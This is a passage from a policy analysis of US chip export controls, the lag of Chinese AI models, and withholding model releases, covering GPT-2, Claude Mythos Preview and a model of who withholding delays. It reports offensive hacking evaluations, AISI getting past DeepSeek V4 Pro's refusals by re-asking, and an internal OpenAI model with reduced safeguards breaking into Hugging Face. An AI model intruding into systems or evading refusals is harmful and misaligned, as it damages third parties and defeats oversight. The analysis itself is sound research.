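| CAISI's combined score | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind |
| Epoch's capability index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | A little over 4 months behind |
| Arena, front-end coding | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Ahead of leading American models |
| Simulated network attack | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Step 17 of 32, against 28.5 |
| LiveBench | October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% behind |
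| Artificial Analysis index | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 points, against 65 |

The last row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which adds that Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models. The lag also depends on when it is measured. It drops when a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one. Kimi K3 was four months behind in July, and that lag would have grown to seven months by October if no better Chinese model had followed. Most of this evidence fits a lag of four to eight months in general ability, a larger one in hacking, and little or none in some everyday uses.

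### Why the lag is not the effect of the controls

Epoch's record of the lag starts in 2023, after the first chip rule of October 2022, so nobody can use it to compare the lag before and after the rule. The lag was largest in 2023 and 2024 and then narrowed, while the United States tightened its rules in October 2023 and December 2024. It probably narrowed because Chinese companies were still using chips they had bought earlier, and because they learned to copy OpenAI's step-by-step reasoning models, which gave a large gain for little computing power, rather than because the controls helped China.

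Chinese companies would have trailed even without the controls, because they have less to spend on data centres than American cloud companies, though the controls explain some of that difference. France's Mistral can buy any chip Nvidia sells, but its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored more than four points below DeepSeek's R1, released that January, on Epoch's index. This shows that free access to chips is not enough to close the gap, but not that chips are unimportant, because Mistral has much less money than the largest Chinese companies.

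The supply figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the lag the controls caused. Suppose that capability depends on the computing power available for training, and that this grows by a factor *g* each year. If a developer would have had *k* times as much without the controls, then:

delay in months = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)

The delay from the controls is the time that growth in computing power takes to make up for the missing chips. The computing power behind large training runs grew about 4.4-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. At that rate, the delay is a little over one month if the controls removed a seventh of China's chip supply, and about three months if they removed a third.

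The formula probably exaggerates the delay. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the leading American companies' computing power at about ten times that of their Chinese rivals. The formula would give a lag of 19 months for that gap, but the measured average is seven. Either extra computing power helps less than the formula assumes, or Chinese developers make up much of the difference in other ways. On the other hand, the controls cut China's capacity to train models by more than they cut its total supply of computing power, which raises the estimate. A delay of one to three months by the end of 2025 seems reasonable, which is about the size of the error in measuring the lag.

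People on both sides of the debate over chip controls have used DeepSeek as evidence. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is a speculative guess. R1 performed nearly as well as o1, which shows that a developer can follow a new method with much less computing power once someone else has found it. R1 is weaker evidence about strict controls, because DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800, which was legal to sell to China until October 2023. The company had also built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*.

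### What Chinese developers say holds them back

Two days after the United States restricted the rental of chips abroad in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when the company could train its next models. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Alibaba was still working out the consequences and warned that the rule could disrupt some of its overseas data centres. The Hindustan Times reports that engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told reporters that research, and especially the release of new models, had slowed repeatedly over the past year, partly for lack of computing power. DeepSeek did not comment. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, had already suggested that the gap with the United States might be widening, and Zhipu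 has reportedly postponed releases since the November rule.

Companies have reasons to exaggerate the controls' effects. A listed company has to warn shareholders about risks, but it is also more comfortable to blame a late model on an American rule than on a failed training run, and complaining may help get the rule relaxed. Lau's remark does go against one of Tencent's interests, because Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips and it is awkward to admit that the whole industry depends on Nvidia's. The engineers spoke anonymously, so they had less to gain, but each sees only one company.

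Chinese companies' actions are better evidence of a computing shortage than their statements. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after it released Kimi K3, then limited usage again in October after an update. In mid-November DeepSeek cut the length of documents its chatbot would read, reportedly to free chips for training. Turning away customers loses companies revenue, so the shortage is real. But the controls may not have caused all of it, because any company with a suddenly popular product can run out of servers, and Chinese companies have less money to buy them.

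### Did scarcity make Chinese AI more efficient?

In November 2024 Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, then one of the largest open-weight models. It had trained the model on Nvidia's H20, a chip that American rules still allowed. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines the published training code and describes three techniques Tencent used. Tencent split the model into many specialised parts, only a few of which work on any given piece of text. It stored numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which takes less memory and speeds up training. It also used free software from Microsoft to spread the model across many chips with little time lost to communication between them.

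Gupta and colleagues conclude that controls based on hardware thresholds are futile. But these methods were not a response to the controls. Google introduced that 16-bit format in 2019, and American university labs use many of the same methods because they cannot afford the best chips. Tencent would probably have used them even if it had plenty of H100s, since they save money on any chip.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted papers on saving computing power, such as compressing models, cutting memory use or running AI on phones, and found that China's output rose relative to America's after the 2022 controls. They subtracted the American count from the Chinese count and compared the result with the same difference just before the controls. But China's total output of AI papers was also rising fast relative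 to America's, so the difference would have grown even if Chinese researchers had devoted the same share of their work to efficiency as before. Comparing the share of each country's AI papers that dealt with efficiency would be more convincing.

Chinese developers would have had good reasons to economise even without the controls. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, and the controls explain only part of that difference. Chinese companies are also fighting a price war at home, where efficiency is an advantage. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Epoch's essay points out that a shortage of chips may push companies to try riskier ideas, and DeepSeek has invented methods that others now use. But testing an idea on a large model takes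 a lot of computing power, and most of the big advances of the past decade, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. The controls probably strengthened Chinese companies' existing habit of economising.

### Learning from American models

A developer can also save computing power by training its model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, and several Chinese companies deny relying on distillation.

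Epoch's essay tries to estimate how much distillation helps. One test used the answers of DeepSeek's R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. A version close to R1's size got 94% on a set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97%, and 62% on hard science questions, against 72%. The smallest version, with about a twenty-fifth of R1's active parameters, still got 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. So distillation passes on narrow skills easily and broad knowledge much less well. Epoch guesses that it makes a tenfold gap in computing power several times smaller but doesn't close it. Distillation also needs little text. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

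If that is right, distillation weakens the chip controls, because access to American models partly makes up for the chips the US government withholds. Distillation would also help explain why the lag has not fallen below four months. A developer that learns from an American model can stay close behind but cannot get ahead, because it has to wait for the model's release and then spend perhaps three months on its own training run.

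Distillation might also explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A plausible reason is that the public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests, leaving fewer good answers to learn from. American companies have also begun hiding more of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026. Those decisions may affect the lag in 2027 as much as the chip rules do.

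### Did the controls create a market for Chinese chips?

The Hindustan Times, citing people familiar with the work, reports that DeepSeek has been training its next main model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek has not confirmed this. If V5 succeeds, it will be evidence that Chinese chips can train a model near the frontier. Leading Chinese companies have so far mostly trained such models on Nvidia chips.

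China wanted to replace foreign chips before the controls began. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a Chinese government plan from September 2015 that aimed to basically replace imports in key industries by 2025. The United States first restricted chip sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, more than two years later. On this view, China would have pushed for domestic chips whatever the United States did.

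Despite the official target, Chinese companies for years mostly ignored Beijing's preference for domestic chips. Nvidia once held more than 90% of China's market for AI chips, according to James in *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, report claims*. Companies had no reason to rewrite their software for a slower chip when they could buy the best one, but the controls gave them a reason to do so. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that American pressure has made the Chinese effort more urgent and unified, and the history of the market supports this.

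By August 2025, Beijing was already turning Nvidia's chips away, and since then the effects of the US controls have been hard to separate from those of China's own restrictions. Chinese regulators have reportedly required state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips and told projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign ones. They also reportedly barred ByteDance, Nvidia's largest Chinese customer that year, from using its chips in new data centres. A Chinese company that chooses Huawei today might be complying with either government's rules. Still, Beijing was able to turn Nvidia away partly because the US controls had already made Nvidia an unreliable supplier and given Huawei several years of customers.

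The controls changed what Chinese companies do most clearly by pushing them to use domestic chips, though this has affected how they run models more than how they train them. Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the biggest American data centre.

### Did the controls push China towards open weights?

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, unlike most leading American ones. Jin and colleagues argue that the controls contributed to this difference, because companies that fear losing access to foreign technology have more use for models they can run and modify themselves.

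Jin and colleagues' main evidence is an event study, which tracks what changed in the weeks around a specific date. They studied four American decisions: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip-making, and the chip rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For each, they counted how often developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, copied projects related to language models into their own accounts. Copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American developers. The study also compared these projects with ones unrelated to language models, to rule out a general rise in Chinese activity.

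The location data are weak. The study assigns copies made before about six in the evening to China and later ones to the United States. If the times are in Universal Time, as GitHub's usually are, the Chinese group also includes Europe's working day and the American morning. Other events may also have affected the results. DeepSeek released V3 about three weeks after the December 2024 rule, and a popular new Chinese model would increase copying with or without the rule. The study also measures what developers copied, which doesn't directly show why companies published their models.

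Chinese policy favoured openness before the controls, as Jin and colleagues themselves document. A government strategy in 2015 encouraged open collaboration, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 promoted open-source software. Competition explains a lot of the rest. Baidu had been committed to closed models but opened ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's success as a reason. Companies trying to catch up often publish their models to win users, and Meta did the same in the United States without a chip shortage. Companies can also reverse the choice. Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases, even though the controls have become stricter.

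The controls may have given Chinese companies a more practical reason to publish their weights. Other people can then run the models on their own chips, which helps a developer that doesn't have enough servers for its customers. But neither this nor the GitHub data shows that Chinese companies would have kept their models closed if they had had more chips, and openness seems to be the change the controls influenced least.

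### What economists have measured

Several studies measure how companies respond when they lose access to American technology, though none follows AI developers. They use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* finds no harm to innovation among the thirty companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index. These companies are all from the United States and allied countries, so the study doesn't measure how the controls affected Chinese companies. The companies in the index that had told investors the October 2022 rules affected them increased research spending by 68% over the next two years, compared with the two years before. The others increased theirs by 27%. The affected companies sold AI chips and the machines to make them,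 just as demand for AI took off, and the study gives this as a likely explanation for their larger increase. The study is reasonable evidence that the controls did not cripple American chip companies, but it is not evidence that the controls helped them.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) studied the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. It compared the financial records of listed and unlisted Chinese companies from 2012 to 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, but did not significantly affect solvency. The data cannot show whether listed companies moved business to new, unlisted affiliates. If many did, the true losses are smaller. The US government also picks companies for the list because of what they do, so the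 unlisted ones are an imperfect comparison.

Smaller companies might still innovate more. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied an older rule that provided an unusually good comparison group. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of products with military uses. Officials removed 18 of the draft's 77 product categories after a review. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with those that had imported only the removed ones, 10,382 companies in all.

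Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5%, and imports from other countries did not make up the loss. The affected companies then raised research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the restricted products, though they had filed very few before. The research spending result is less certain than the patent result because it lost statistical significance when Liu and colleagues matched each affected company to a similar unaffected one, although another check supported it. The companies' sales also fell slightly, so the extra research had not yet brought commercial gains.

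This is good evidence that export controls can make companies work harder on substitutes. Applying it to AI chips is risky, though, because the 2007 rule covered many products that Chinese companies could plausibly learn to make. The best AI chips depend on Dutch machines and on manufacturing skills that took TSMC decades to acquire.

Studies disagree about how the Entity List affected Chinese companies' patenting. Albertson and colleagues cite several in which listed companies filed more patents and spent more of their revenue on research. Other economists, using similar methods, found fewer and less valuable patents, mainly because Chinese companies lost American collaborators. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) also found less exchange between the two countries, with American applicants filing 12% to 40% fewer patents in China in restricted fields, relative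 to unrestricted ones. A Chinese company may therefore do more research while learning less from abroad. Patent counts don't show which effect matters more for AI, where developers rarely patent their best methods.

### The remote-access rule and 2027

The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad is a new opportunity to measure the controls' effect. In October, the Institute for Progress estimated that rented chips could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to CNA, so the rule targets a large share of the total.

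Supporters of the controls expect the gap to grow. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis told reporters that the rule would shut most Chinese developers out of rented chips. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could reach nine months, up from three to six, if limits on distillation also hold. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement across the board would double America's lead in computing power in 2027. By the formula above, halving China's supply would add five or six months to the lag, which is a similar result.

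Chinese analysts disagree more about whether the gap matters than about the gap itself. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst quoted in the state-run newspaper Global Times, expects it to persist for "quite some time" but thinks China can match or beat the United States at making AI cheap and widely available. Ma Jihua, another analyst, expects the loss of Nvidia chips to speed up the move to Chinese ones. Lau also expects Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run and says the industry is progressing fast. Rui Ma of the research firm Tech Buzz China expects the same shift but doubts that it will help soon. Chinese companies are also looking to rent chips in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious link to China.

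The timing makes this rule a better test than the earlier ones. Rush Doshi, a former White House official, said that a scandal at Nvidia prompted it, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. If so, Washington was not simply reacting to how well Chinese models were doing, which would have made the rule's effects harder to identify. But American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the same autumn, Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China, and Huawei plans two new chips for 2027. Any of these could cause a wider lag by the end of 2027.

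Comparing Chinese companies would separate some of the possible causes. ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models on rented chips in Southeast Asia, while DeepSeek has trained in China. If the two renters fall behind DeepSeek during 2027, the rule is the most likely reason, because the limits on distillation apply to all three. Models released in early 2027 will be weak evidence, since companies will have trained many of them before the rule took effect. The comparison also covers only three companies, and DeepSeek is changing chips at the same time, so problems with its V5 model could hide the effect.

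## Does holding a model back from release buy time?

Chip controls keep inputs from a rival. A developer can also hold back a finished model, by giving a few users access first or by keeping the weights (the trained parameters) on its own servers. The delay ends when someone else offers a model about as good, so its length depends largely on rivals. Its value depends on how people use the time.

### GPT-2, one size at a time

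In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. It feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It then released those versions from smallest to largest.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
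| February | 124 million | A paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, and a basic detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months, and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 so that it could check the model for bias and prepare for misuse, and so that the public could get used to such models, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). It gave four research groups early access to them. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more willing to release it. A centre at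 the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and showed that it could then produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Staff saw people discuss misusing the model, mostly because of the press coverage, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. Those people showed little technical skill, and nobody seemed to be writing code to misuse it. OpenAI could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

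The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the delay prevented any. There was still no visible misuse on the forums after August, when anyone could download a version whose text readers found almost as convincing as the full model's. A likelier explanation is that GPT-2 was not yet much use to spammers. Solaiman and colleagues note that getting consistently convincing messages out of it still took a lot of human supervision.

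### What the nine months changed

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months, but a similar model was publicly available after about six. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs that month, partly to show that it could be done. Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large as GPT-2. In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

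According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen complained that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output. Researchers could still train detectors on the samples OpenAI published from all four sizes of the model, which partly answers this objection. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little in itself because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent.

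Holding a model back bought a few months. OpenAI's delay affected other developers' practices more clearly than it affected what people could download. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of Grover, their generator of fake news. Hugging Face, which hosts and builds language models, decided not to release some of its own. AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator about as large as those already public. Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in showing that others followed it, but these groups did hold models back, and some explicitly cited its approach.

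Few developers of downloadable models kept delaying the release of their weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases chosen to show different approaches. OpenAI released GPT-2's full weights 264 days after announcing the model, and Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing it. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss were downloadable on the day they were announced.

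A different form of restriction lasted, in which the developer keeps the weights for good and sells access over the internet. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in 2020, and AI21 Labs and the Chinese company Inspur followed. Fear of misuse was one reason, but a company that earns money from access would keep its weights private anyway, so it is hard to credit the GPT-2 experiment with much of this outcome.

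### Two years to a public GPT-3

The public waited far longer for a downloadable equivalent of GPT-3. The researcher Ben Cottier studied nine similar models. For each, he recorded whether the developer had published its training settings, code, data and weights, and why. He then estimated how much sooner or later other groups would have succeeded if developers had published more or less, using evidence such as the dates on a project's code and the logbook of a training run. His estimates are judgments, with 90% intervals.

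Meta took about two years to match GPT-3, releasing OPT-175B in May 2022. Google and DeepMind had built better models in the meantime but kept them private. Outsiders therefore waited about two years for a comparable model, but the richest rivals needed less time to build one.

The details OpenAI published about GPT-3 helped other developers somewhat. Before training a model, a developer must choose many settings, such as how fast the model adjusts its parameters, and finding good ones takes expensive trial runs. Cottier estimated that knowing GPT-3's settings saved a developer copying the model 8% of the computing cost, or about $440,000, with an interval from $68,000 to $1.6 million. EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group, reused GPT-3's settings for its GPT-NeoX-20B because it could not afford the trial runs to find its own.

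| Information | Time saved for EleutherAI | Time saved for Meta |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's settings, which OpenAI published | 2 weeks (0 to 6) | No estimate |
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had published it | 2 months (1 to 6) | 2 weeks (1 to 6) |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them, if available | 4 weeks (1 to 10) | No estimate |

These savings are small compared with the two-year wait. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B covers only about eleven weeks, so most of the wait came before Meta started training. Secrecy about methods explains a few months at most, and the rest was the time it took to get the money and skills and decide to try. Once more companies had the money, the skills and the will to try, a developer could no longer expect holding a model back to buy two years.

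Publishing GPT-3's weights in 2020 would have ended the wait immediately. Cottier doubted it would have sped up the next generation of models much, because leading developers were short of computing power and engineers, not access to older models. If he is right, keeping GPT-3 closed delayed the people who would have used and adapted it much more than it delayed the leading developers.

### Leaks

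A partial release can quickly become a full one. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. The second-smallest version, with 13 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on most of Meta's benchmarks and could run on a single chip, so the leak gave hobbyists a better model than any they could previously run themselves. Within weeks, university groups and hobbyists were building chatbots on LLaMA.

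The weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, had also leaked the year before. Stability AI offered the model as an online service first and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The leak only brought the planned release forward a little, whereas Meta lost control of who could use LLaMA.

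In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for nearly anyone to use. The leak may have made that decision easier, since there was less to protect, but Meta had already shared OPT-175B with researchers and had its own commercial reasons for openness. Solaiman and colleagues noted in 2019 that each extra partner raises the chance of a leak. Developers avoid most of this risk if partners use the model on the developer's servers and never hold the weights.

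### The window in 2026

Downloadable models now catch up much faster than they did with GPT-3, in about four months on the general index from Epoch AI.

Hacking ability matters more for deciding whether to withhold a model, and the lag there is a little longer. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on simulated attacks against whole networks. The lag was therefore four to seven months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's cyber skills matched those of Opus 4.6.

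AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seemed to be shrinking. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for the later GLM-5.3, using Epoch's combined cyber score. The trend is uncertain because AISI has not published its 2025 results model by model and the two organisations use different tests. Four to seven months is a reasonable range for 2026.

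AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. When it ends, attackers get the ability without the safeguards, because nobody can monitor or ban someone using a downloaded model. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. The ability also gets cheaper. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far.

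### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would not release the model generally. It gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026).

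AISI's tests supported the claim about the model's ability. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack to take over a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-protected company.

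By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Finding flaws was easier than repairing them. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, and published figures for each step towards a repair.

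| Step, as of 22 May 2026 | Open-source flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 |
| People checked | 1,752 |
| Checkers confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Checkers confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers as serious | 530 |
| Maintainers patched | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked for raw reports. Only 14% of the 530 had a patch. Anthropic points out that most reports were still within the usual 90-day period before public disclosure, and that its count probably missed some patches. But a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them.

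Some of this repair work would have happened without Mythos Preview. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Mozilla's comparison suggests that Mythos Preview found many more flaws than a weaker model, although Mozilla's staff may also have searched harder the second time. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which benefits if people think the model is powerful and the programme is working.

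On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools. The 200 partners are therefore a small start, though many of them maintain software that millions of people use. Later that month Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, but a US order soon interrupted the release. Anthropic's own delay had lasted about two months.

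### When did others catch up with Mythos Preview?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. On AISI's hardest short tasks it succeeded 71.4% of the time, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and it finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, Digital Today reports. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. So Anthropic kept a small lead, but within about two weeks the public could buy access to a model that was nearly as capable.

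The public version of GPT-5.5 has safeguards against hacking, but AISI tests what models can do without them. For someone who wants a capable model with no safeguards, the date that matters is the release of a comparable open-weight model. The strongest candidate last summer was Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published on 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Kimi K3 fell short in the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, about the same as Opus 4.6 in February, and finished once in ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports no verified successes on its harder set of tasks. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and one success in ten attempts is enough for an attacker who can keep trying against a weakly defended network. According to Moonshot's guidance,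 running K3 privately takes a cluster of at least 64 AI chips, which rules out most small-time criminals unless they rent access.

Based on AISI's lag of four to seven months, counted from April, an open-weight model should match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months. Both estimates suggest that withholding Mythos Preview kept its full ability from attackers without their own frontier lab for several months longer than its two-week lead over GPT-5.5.

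Meanwhile, closed models have improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Defenders who spent the summer preparing for attackers with Mythos Preview will need to prepare again for attackers with this level of capability, probably by mid-2027 if the lag holds.

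### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey's paper mathematically analyzes the decision to hold a model back. It assumes that people without access will eventually build, steal or buy a substitute. The effect of the restriction depends mainly on how long attackers and defenders each take to get one. If skilled attackers get substitutes sooner than defenders do, restricting the model delays defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop.

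In Commey's starting values, skilled attackers take 1.05 years on average to get a substitute for a withheld model, and defenders take 1.43. The chance of getting one is constant over time, so the share who have one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−t/average wait). Casual attackers, who would never find a substitute on their own, also affect the result. The table compares a developer that withholds its model for a year with one that publishes it at once.

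| Group | Has a substitute after a year anyway | Extra share with the ability if the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Casual attackers | 0% | 100% |

Withholding the model keeps it from more defenders than skilled attackers, but from casual attackers most of all. Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on how much damage casual attackers would do, how much protection the extra defenders would build, and how much it matters that nobody can recall published weights. If casual misuse is rare and skilled attackers already have a substitute, withholding does more harm than good, because it takes tools from defenders and nothing from the most dangerous attackers. If defenders can get substitutes faster than attackers, publishing helps attackers more than defenders.

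Solaiman and colleagues reached a similar view of GPT-2 without the mathematics. They expected the staged release to affect mainly low- and medium-skilled abusers, because a determined state could build its own model.

Project Glasswing is closer to another option in Commey's model, in which chosen defenders get the model first. The head start works only if they finish their defences before attackers find a substitute. Commey's formula simplifies, when the window is long, to:

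chance that defenders finish first = attackers' average wait / (attackers' average wait + defenders' average time to deploy)

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. The chance that defenders finish first is 3 / (3 + 24), or 11%, and lengthening a one-year window barely changes it. With numbers closer to Glasswing's, suppose attackers take four months. The chance is then about 90% if a patch takes two weeks and protects people immediately, but 50% if it takes four months to write, ship and install. So paying maintainers to patch faster could help as much as extending the delay.

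These numbers are only illustrative, and Commey says the same of the paper's own. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing the weights with safeguards was best in 44%, giving defenders a head start in 31%, keeping permanent control in 18%, and publishing with few restrictions in 7%. Those shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions. Permanent control was best in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32% with wider ones. Commey also assumes that each group finds substitutes independently, although a leak like LLaMA's would give everyone a substitute on the same day.

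Restrictions can also delay defenders in the middle of an attack. In July 2026 Hugging Face found that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its systems. The commercial AI models it tried refused to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder because the records contained real attack commands. Staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, Commey reports. The intruder was mainly an internal OpenAI model running with reduced safeguards during a test. Anthropic now lets vetted security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards, which should help if they are vetted before an emergency.

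Users can also lose access that a provider grants. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends that countries without a frontier developer keep open-weight models as a fallback. And a company that sells access to its model profits from restricting it whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, so its decision to withhold the model is weak evidence that the delay is useful.

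## What happened when governments cut off access to a model?

Developers usually decide when to hold back a model, but governments have twice made that decision for them, almost without warning. Italy cut off ChatGPT in spring 2023, and the United States cut off Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Economists can treat these cut-offs as natural experiments because users had no time to prepare. If users' work changed that week and the work of similar people elsewhere did not, the cut-off is the likely cause. But in both cases economists studied people who use AI, and the evidence about the companies that build it comes only from release dates and announcements.

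### Italy, spring 2023

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Garante was investigating a possible data breach and saw no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train the model.

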